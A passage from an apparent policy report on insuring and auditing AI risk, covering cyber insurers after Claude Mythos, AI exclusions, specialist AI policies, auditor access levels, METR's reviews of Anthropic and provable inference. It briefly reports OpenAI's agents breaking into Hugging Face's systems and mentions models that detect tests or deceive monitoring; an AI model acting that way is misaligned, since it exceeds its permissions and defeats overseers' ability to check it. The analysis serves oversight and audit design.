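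Insurance may still have suited these firms. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt and may ignore safety rules, whereas an insurer can charge them for the risk in advance.

### Why a tank is easier to inspect than software

An insurer could learn most of what it needed to know about a tank from its age, its material and the number of its walls. Engineers knew that rust caused most serious leaks and that fibreglass prevented rust. Unlike rust, a criminal who finds one weakness closed will look for another. Leaks at different stations also mostly happen independently, while a flaw in a widely used operating system can expose thousands of an insurer's customers on the same day.

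The government had also made leaks hard to hide. From 1993 every tank system needed some form of leak detection, and owners had to report a suspected leak within a day. State inspectors checked 30% to 40% of the tanks in Michigan and Illinois each year, and tested the ground whenever an owner closed or replaced one. Insurers did not have to gather all this information themselves, and outsiders could check whether insurance was working. The success in Michigan therefore shows insurance working alongside disclosure, and it offers little support for replacing disclosure with insurance.

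AI models are easier to examine than tanks in one respect. Trout points out that testers can cheaply attack a live model to find its faults, whereas nobody could do that to a nuclear power station. But an insurer would still need to know which faults lead to expensive claims, and AI does not yet have an equivalent of the decades of engineering research on rusting steel.

### Cyber insurers and Claude Mythos

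On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a technical preview of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to fix flaws before attackers found them. Cyber insurers had to decide whether prices based on past attacks still made sense.

Cyber insurance prices and policies changed little at first in response to the AI model Mythos. The broker Willis Towers Watson, in guidance published by Airmic, an association of risk managers, saw no evidence of immediate changes to either, and explained that cyber policies generally cover attacks whatever tools the attackers use. *After Mythos*, by the cyber insurer Coalition, describes the model as a real turning point but not the end of cyber insurance.

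Others worried that insurers would react too slowly. In remarks reported by Insurance Times, Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon said that insurers base prices on past claims and work in 12-month cycles. Simon Hughes of the insurer Cowbell, quoted in Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*, feared the model could find unknown flaws on a scale nobody could defend against.

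CyberCube estimated how far loss ratios could rise above plan in a year before insurers could change their prices. It put the chance of a 10-point rise at 25%, of a 20-point rise at 10%, and of a 30-point rise, as happened with ransomware, at a few per cent. After a 30-point rise, an insurer that had planned to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims would pay out 90%, before counting its running costs. CyberCube added that falling premiums could make such rises more likely.

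Some in the industry concluded that insurers needed to see more of their customers' systems. George Grimshaw of Clear Group argued in Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, needed a deeper understanding of each client. Tom Draper of Coalition told S&P Global that if attackers were using advanced tools to scan companies for weaknesses, insurers had to do the same when choosing customers. By July, however, the feared wave of claims had not clearly arrived. Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive interviewed in Sclafane (2026), *Mythos Myths*, thought that defenders had the advantage.

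Cyber insurance premiums kept falling. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, has warned that AI has increased cyber risk tenfold, but Sellers (2026) found in October that the warnings had not affected prices. Insurers may share Williamson's view, or they may be competing too hard to charge more. Either way, a company that uses its premium to judge whether to spend more on security will currently get no warning.

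Some insurers have instead limited what they will pay. *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys* (Hinton, 2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The owner of the key gets the bill for the AI the criminals use. Several insurers, including QBE, now set a lower maximum payout for this kind of loss, which gives customers a stronger reason to guard their keys and spares the insurer from checking whether they do.

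## What will insurers cover for AI, and what do they ask to see?

In 2025 and 2026 a few insurers wrote new policies for AI, and many more asked regulators for permission to exclude it from their existing ones. A company that uses a frontier model may therefore hold a specialist policy that explicitly covers AI errors, an ordinary policy that doesn't mention them, or an ordinary policy that excludes them. As with cyber attacks, an insurer that excludes AI errors has little reason to ask how often they happen.

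The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover designed for AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington policy institute.

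### What insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 ways AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. These include false answers, copied text, deepfake fraud, and hidden instructions that trick an AI agent into leaking data. Fourteen of the products explicitly cover AI, six are ordinary types of insurance such as cyber and professional liability, and the remaining six entries are exclusions.

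That makes 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each one independently, using AI models to help find sources, and then discussed their disagreements. If they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The insurer publicly claims to cover the loss | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
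| Excluded | The policy expressly removes it | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little evidence | 969 | – |

Of the 461 combinations on which insurers take some position, slightly more than half are claims of cover. These claims come from marketing material and regulatory filings, and they don't show what an insurer would pay. If a product page listed hallucinations as covered, the coders marked it as affirmative without seeing the contract, which might have a low limit or many conditions. Leung and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound.

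The method also gives more credit to vague wording. AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works) gets credit for covering 44 of the 55 threats, largely because it uses broad phrases such as "AI agent failure". Munich Re's much older product gets credit for only 12, because the company describes precisely what it guarantees.

The count of 91 excluded combinations is probably too low. Two of the six exclusions account for 72 of them, while the coders counted only three threats for the most widely available exclusion, from the data company Verisk. Leung and colleagues expect that exclusion to exclude much more in practice. The study also gives equal weight to a start-up's policy with a handful of customers and an exclusion that a large insurer could add to thousands of policies.

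Cover looks much narrower in a table that the Geneva Association adapted from the broker Aon. The table checks 14 AI risks against the eight main types of corporate insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. Some of those are probably losses that the type of insurance never covered, even when AI wasn't involved. The table also leaves out the specialist products that supply most of the affirmative cover in the study by Leung and colleagues.

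Even where cover exists, it may not match the losses companies suffer. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may be more common than this suggests, since a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news, but the insurers have published no record of their AI claims that would show whether it is.

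### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Until recently, ordinary policies mostly covered AI losses because they did not exclude them. Insurers call this silent AI, after the silent cover for cyber attacks that surprised them in 2017. The broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. In July AIUC estimated, in a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it has an interest in a high figure.

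Insurers can now easily address AI explicitly in their general liability policies. In January 2026, Verisk's subsidiary ISO, which drafts the standard wording on which most American general liability insurers base their policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the separate cover for a company's products and finished work.

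Suppose the pharmacy chain's general liability policy would normally pay the patient who took two medicines on a chatbot's advice. If the insurer adds CG 40 47, the chain must pay the $2 million itself. If the insurer adds CG 40 48, the policy still covers the patient's claim, but it no longer covers the chain if the chatbot defames a doctor.

The wording of CG 40 47 is open to dispute. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes it as applying to harm "arising out of" any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. If a pharmacist used a chatbot to draft a leaflet and then rewrote most of it, a court might have to decide whether an error in the final version arose out of the chatbot. Lyons gives the example of a camera system that passes thousands of faulty products before anyone notices. That system only marks products as good or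 bad, so it isn't obvious that it creates "responses".

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further, filing an exclusion in late 2025 for "any actual or alleged use" of AI in policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of pension funds. If a patient sues over a leaflet that a pharmacist wrote without AI, and wrongly alleges that a chatbot wrote it, the insurer could still invoke the exclusion. Patients' lawyers usually want insurance to cover the claim, so they may leave AI out of the complaint, which would make harm from AI harder to count.

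More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Companies seeking exclusions include Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and these figures do not show how many policies contain one. AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Jergler that adoption will probably follow the rise in filings. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals.

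Insurers have little experience to base AI premiums on. CSIS lists losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's false answer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and concludes that any premium is a guess. CSIS treats these as the same kind of failure, but Anthropic's settlement was over pirated books, and an insurer could price that risk separately from chatbot errors.

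Claims may also be rarer than the filings suggest. Testudo, which sells insurance against generative AI lawsuits, reports that such lawsuits more than doubled in the United States between 2024 and 2025. But John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date," according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Doyle warned against broad exclusions, and his colleague Nick Studer argued that insurers will often find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

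### Specialist policies

A small group of companies sells the cover that ordinary insurers are removing.

| Seller | On sale since | What it covers | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | A model performing worse than an agreed standard | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Underperformance, false answers, breaches of regulations | $25 million |
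| AIUC | July 2025 | Agents' false answers, copied material, data leaks | $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Not reported |

Munich Re's product works like the warranties in economic theory. The company selling an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. If a vendor promises that its system will misread no more than 2% of invoices and it misreads 5%, the customer is entitled to compensation without having to show that anybody was careless. The premium rises with the number of uses, and regular reports let Munich Re notice early if several customers' systems start to fail.

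Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which means they choose customers and set terms on behalf of insurers who supply the money. Armilla's backers include Chaucer and Axis. The company that assesses the risk therefore does not pay most of the claims, which weakens the argument that insurers will inspect carefully because their own money is at stake. The backers can correct this by withdrawing if claims are too high, but Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability policies for less than two years when Leung and colleagues studied them.

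Some larger insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven types of policy in June 2026. AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policy since October 2024, but only to companies that develop or run their own generative models, not to businesses that rely on a service such as ChatGPT.

A limit of $25 million or $50 million would easily cover claims from the pharmacy's injured patient and ten more patients with similar injuries. It would cover only a small part of the losses if the same wrong answer had injured 500 people, or if the customer were a frontier developer.

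### How much cover do the developers have?

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity (the money insurers are willing to risk on one kind of loss) for companies that provide models. By contrast, a large corporation can buy billions of dollars of cover for its buildings, because insurers have long experience with fires and storms.

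The policy is also small compared with the developers' revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so $300 million would equal a little over three days' revenue. A developer of that size can pay for ordinary lawsuits without insurance. It needs insurance for very large losses, but can't buy enough to cover them. If it has to pay for most of its losses anyway, its insurer has limited power over how it behaves, because a developer that dislikes the insurer's safety conditions could drop the policy and keep operating, unless the law or its customers required it to have one.

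OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Microsoft, Google and Meta already use captives for some of their risks. If a developer puts $1 billion into a captive, victims may benefit, because the developer can't easily spend that money on computer chips before they claim it. But unless the captive also buys cover from outside insurers, claims are still paid only from the developer's own money. The captive also doesn't bring in anyone new to examine the model, because the developer assesses its own risk.

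Anthropic was also reportedly considering using investors' money to settle future claims. Like a captive, this would leave the losses with the company's owners, who will soon include members of the public if it lists its shares as planned.

Anthropic had to tell future shareholders in its October 2026 filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

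The warning is an important admission from a company that has tried to buy the cover. It isn't a forecast, since companies fill this part of a filing with things that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. More capital could solve a shortage of capacity, but it wouldn't give insurers the expertise to judge how likely a frontier model is to cause a disaster. They would need people who understand such models and material for those people to examine, much of which Anthropic controls.

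### What underwriters ask to see

In mid-2025 underwriters asked for very little information about AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 people in that market and found that most answers were based on opinion because insurers had collected so little data. Insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI. This follows from silent cover, since an insurer that hasn't thought about AI doesn't ask about it on the application form.

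Some insurers now ask about AI. Beazley's underwriters require customers to answer questions about how they govern it, and insurers that cover discrimination claims by employees increasingly want documents showing how a company checks its hiring software for bias. The answers can reveal that nobody supervises a chatbot, but these questions have the same weakness as the cyber questionnaires.

Other insurers want test results. AIUC links its policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgage applications before agreeing to insure its performance. An insurer can test a tool this way without seeing the model's weights or training data. Suppose a lender has 5,000 old applications and knows the right decision for each. If the tool gets 100 of them wrong, its error rate is about 2%, and the insurer can use that rate to set a price, as long as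 future applications resemble the old ones and the vendor doesn't change the model.

This method works badly for rare and serious failures. If a model passes every one of n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a chatbot gives fatal advice less than once in a million conversations, the insurer would need about three million realistic conversations with no fatal answers, and it would have to be able to recognise a fatal answer. An insurer would learn more about such failures from the developer's records of past incidents and its red-team results (findings from people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave).

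The pharmacy chain can't supply that material because it doesn't have it. It can tell an insurer that a pharmacist checks every answer about combining medicines, and let the insurer test the chatbot. Only the model's developer knows how often earlier versions gave dangerous answers, or what changed in the last update. CSIS gives this as a reason why insurers find it easier to cover companies that control their own models, the kind AXA XL covers. An underwriter can check where such a company's training data came from and how it tested the model. AXA XL may also have worried that thousands of one provider's customers would make claims at once.

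Incident logs can be just as hard to get. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked for a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS published its report in September. An insurer covering Hugging Face would have wanted the same record to decide whether its policy applied. Coverage under some cyber policies depends on what a "user" did, and if that word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue agent.

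Insurers also struggle to judge the models that might attack their customers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because they could not properly evaluate frontier models. It said that developers restricted access to the most dangerous models and that public tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another.

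Customers pay for that uncertainty. Suppose an insurer offers $10 million of cover and thinks the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount is between 0.1% and 5%. Its expected yearly cost is then between $10,000 and $500,000, and a cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range or refuse to sell. If the developer's records showed that the chance was close to 0.5%, the expected cost would be about $50,000. The developer's secrecy could therefore cost a careful customer several hundred thousand dollars a year or leave it without cover.

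Insurers are not known to ask for anything that would show them a frontier model's weights, its training data or its developer's unpublished test results. An insurer negotiating directly with OpenAI or Anthropic could ask for all of these in confidence. CSIS reports that OpenAI's policy is for $300 million and names the broker, but does not say what the insurers inspected.

### Does insurance replace access or move it?

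When an insurer tests a system before covering it, the vendor's customers get an independent check and have less need to run the same tests themselves. A small lender that could never afford those tests benefits from Munich Re's work. For a narrow task with answers that are easy to check, the insurer's testing is a reasonable substitute for giving every customer access.

But the insurer acts in its own interest. If it finds that a mortgage tool wrongly rejects many self-employed applicants, it can protect its money by raising the premium, excluding discrimination claims or declining to sell a policy. It generally has no duty to tell the applicants, a regulator or the tool's other customers, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it to do so. It also has a commercial reason not to publish its findings, because a rival could use them to offer the vendor a cheaper policy without paying for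 any tests.

Outsiders may learn something about a product when an insurer agrees to cover it. Vendors use Armilla's warranty to distinguish themselves when selling to large companies, as the theory of guarantees predicts. A buyer who sees the warranty knows that Armilla was willing to offer it at some price. A vendor without one may have failed Armilla's assessment or never applied.

Exclusions have the opposite effect, because they leave the loss with the customer and no insurer examines the model. A company that loses its cover has more reason to demand information from the developer, but CSIS notes that even large companies have little bargaining power because there are so few frontier developers. The spread of exclusions therefore strengthens the case for access, because customers will carry risks that they can't examine and that insurers have declined to examine.

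### What a published premium would tell the public

A premium can show how risky an insurer considers a developer without disclosing the developer's trade secrets. Suppose two developers each buy $100 million of cover on identical terms, one for $2 million a year and the other for $6 million. If the insurer aims to pay out half its premiums in claims, it expects to pay $1 million a year for the first developer and $3 million for the second. If any claim would use up the whole limit, the insurer puts the yearly chance of a claim at 1% for the first and 3% for the second. Customers, journalists and regulators could see from the premiums that a well-informed outsider considered the second developer three times as risky as the first.

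The public could learn little about the risk of disaster from the figure, though. Two developers might each have a 1% chance of a serious accident, which would cost $100 million for one and $50 billion for the other. If both policies had a $100 million limit, the insurer would owe the same amount in either case, so both developers would pay the same premium. Excluded losses wouldn't affect the price either, so a developer could pay less than a safer rival because its policy covered less. And if AI insurers set prices mainly by revenue, as many cyber insurers have done, a higher premium would mostly indicate a larger company.

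Insurance contracts are private, and neither side has much reason to publish the price. An insurer would reveal the result of its assessment to rivals, and a developer with a high premium would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it. Specialist AI policies are also often sold as surplus lines, the part of the American market for unusual risks, where insurers generally don't have to file their prices with state regulators. Sellers reported that Anthropic's share offering led it to disclose that its directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive. But that insurance mainly covers claims against the people who run the company, so its price is a poor guide to the safety of the company's models.

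Grossman's reasoning about unlabelled boxes implies that a developer with a low premium should announce it, and that customers should be suspicious of developers that don't. But a low premium proves little unless customers can also see the policy's limit and exclusions. Publishing those would show claimants' lawyers how much insurance money was available and how to word a claim to reach it.

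## Can an outside auditor's report stand in for open access?

An insurer that examines a model has good reasons to keep its findings private, but an auditor examines similar material to inform others. The auditor usually publishes a conclusion and keeps much of the evidence confidential. Investors rely on audited accounts without seeing a company's invoices, and some AI developers now hope the public will rely on outside evaluators in the same way.

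The value of an attestation depends on what claim the auditor checked, what the auditor saw, who paid, and who may rely on the result. For example, the developer's claim that its model misses fewer than one dangerous drug interaction in ten thousand is precise enough for a test to disprove, unlike "our model is safe". An auditor who asks the model about 30,000 dangerous combinations and finds no misses can be 95% confident that the claim is true for questions of that kind. If the auditor only reads the developer's own results, it has confirmed little more than that the developer made the claim. An auditor paid by the developer may also worry that an unfavorable report will lose it the next job. And the pharmacy chain would want to know whether it could recover anything from the auditor if the report were false.

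### What each kind of access can establish

Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors can't do rigorous work with only black-box access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the model refuses all 1,000 requests. The auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or sits behind a filter that blocks its answers, so the refusals don't prove that the model is safe, even though one harmful answer would have proved the danger.

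Partial (gray-box) access might include the model's written reasoning, which could contain a correct answer that the model didn't give or mention that the prompt might be a test. With full (white-box) access to the weights, the auditor can retrain the model to stop refusing, or search its internal computations for knowledge missing from its answers.

Even with the weights, an auditor could not learn which tests the developer ran and left unpublished, or how many dangerous conversations its monitoring missed. For that, the auditor needs documents, logs and interviews with staff. The auditor also needs the training data to check whether it contained the test questions. Casper and colleagues called this outside-the-box access.

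Developers had granted little of this access by December 2025. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those who could test a model before launch rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. They rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internals. Some developers also switched to a weaker model without notice when their servers were overloaded, so evaluators could not be sure which model they had tested.

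### Four levels of assurance

Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), wants audit reports to state how much confidence readers should place in them. The paper proposes four levels of confidence. Its contributors include staff of METR, AIUC and other organisations that could gain work if developers commissioned more audits.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
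|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its reasoning, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Partial access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
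| 3: High | Several years | Weights, training data, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Higher levels partly mean that the auditor examines more of the company, because an accurate report on one model can mislead people about its developer. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot has strong safeguards while the developer's own staff use a more capable model with weaker ones. At the first level, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the model under review. Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at the first level and might reach the second by mid-2026.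 The third and fourth levels need technology and institutions that do not yet exist. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest is a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's revenue, so money is not the main obstacle to deeper audits.

### What evaluators saw in 2026

AIUC-1, the standard that the start-up AIUC links to its insurance policies, is mainly for AI agents that companies sell to other businesses. It covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's policies and records, and testers try to make the agent leak data or behave badly. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance gives smaller vendors a reason to adopt safeguards, because they need insurance to win large customers and insurers can insist on the safeguards. Dattani and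 Kvist founded AIUC, so they benefit if vendors accept this argument.

Like an insurer, the auditor can examine only what the vendor has. If the agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, the auditor can't examine OpenAI's records, and OpenAI could change the model after the audit. AIUC's incentives are also mixed, because it gains customers when vendors pass, but the insurers behind its policies lose money if passing is too easy.

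A few nonprofits and government institutes evaluate the frontier models themselves. METR, a nonprofit, publishes the terms of its reviews, which have varied a great deal. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

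METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines its updated review anticipated.

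METR's pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.1 was more limited (METR, 2026). METR could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days, but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the review. It could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

METR saw much more in the autumn, when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as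 Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered the chance. The study resembled AVERI's second level in its length and interviews, but it included less hands-on testing than some first-level audits would.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The report says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot judge for themselves where in that range the true rate lies. METR could say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence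 it could and could not discuss.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share filing as keeping that promise but making other steps to slow development depend on the rest of the industry.

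Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It says it does not publish everything instead, because some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

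One weakness of the comparison with banking is that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority of its own and too many personal ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

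An evaluator without authority can still publish a damaging finding, but only if it keeps its access long enough to discover one. Such a finding might matter a good deal to a company about to sell shares.

### The polluting factories of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent independent engineers to repeat a sample of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more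 for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had simply written down numbers just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Since the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

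A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old system. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment from Anthropic for its reviews. But a developer can still reward a friendly evaluator by inviting it back, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access. They propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the developers they audit and, at the third level, requiring someone other than the developer to pay. Auditors in other fields often have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their fees, but an AI auditor would struggle to meet that limit because there are so few frontier developers.

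Governments could copy the central pool by charging every frontier developer a fee and choosing the auditors themselves. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can do the work and some specialise in a single danger, such as biological weapons. The repeat measurements may be the most useful part to copy. A second team with the same access could redo a sample of the first team's tests, without the developer knowing in advance which ones.

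Repeating a test helps less when people disagree about what the results mean. A second team can check a chimney's soot emissions by measuring them again, but two careful teams could see the same records at Anthropic and disagree about how much AI has sped up its research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks that most developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should for now focus more on investigating open questions than on certifying answers.

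METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face came closer to this ideal. It explained its methods, though not the exact prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can. Such a report helps other developers learn from the failure, whereas a verdict alone would not.

### Proving a claim without showing the model

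Every outsider with access to secrets is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Developers could worry less about leaks if auditors could check a claim without holding the weights.

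A developer and an auditor could run the audit on secure hardware. Some AI chips can keep a program and its data encrypted while running it, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The chips can also sign a statement identifying the program that ran. The developer could load its weights and the auditor its secret test questions. The chip would release only the score, so the auditor would never see the weights and the developer could not train its next model on the questions. OpenMined, which makes software for such tests, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

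Cryptography can also show that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment, a file that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then give each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. A customer can check the proof without having the weights.

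Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and is needed once for each model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer's computer can check it in about 17 seconds. Creating the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. That is far too expensive for every conversation but could be affordable for occasional checks.

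Such checks could reveal when an audit has gone out of date. Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and publishes the commitment to the model's weights with the results. In June, the pharmacy chain could ask for proof that a sample of its answers came from the same weights. If the developer had replaced the model in May, it could not supply that proof. The developer might still have weakened a filter outside the model, so the auditor would need to check the filters separately.

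A proof that a model produced an answer does not show that the answer is right or that the model is safe. Cryptography could in principle prove that a model passed 29,998 of 30,000 secret questions, but not that they were the right questions. Proving that something does not exist would be harder still. A developer could prove many facts about the model it sells while training a more dangerous one on other machines, and an auditor would need an account of all the developer's computing power to rule that out. AVERI's fourth level requires such checks, which are not yet feasible.

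Someone also has to examine the proof system itself. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so people still have to check this by hand. They can do so because Anthropic published the code. A method designed to keep a model secret therefore still depends on openness about the method.

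### Should auditors pay for false reports?

Auditors might check more carefully if they had to pay when their reports were wrong, but courts have long hesitated to require this. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), an accounting firm carelessly certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer, and a company that relied on them to lend the importer money sued the firm. New York's highest court held that the accountants could owe strangers damages for fraud but not for carelessness, partly because nobody could predict how many people might rely on a set of accounts. Many American courts now allow claims for carelessness from a limited group who the auditor knew would use the report. The pharmacy chain might belong to such a group if the auditor wrote its report for the developer's business customers, but the chain's patients would have a harder case.

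Like a small developer, an auditor that charges $500,000 would be judgment-proof if it missed a risk that led to a $50 billion disaster. A nonprofit that audits for free would have little reason to accept any liability, and the few organisations able to do this work might stop if they had to.

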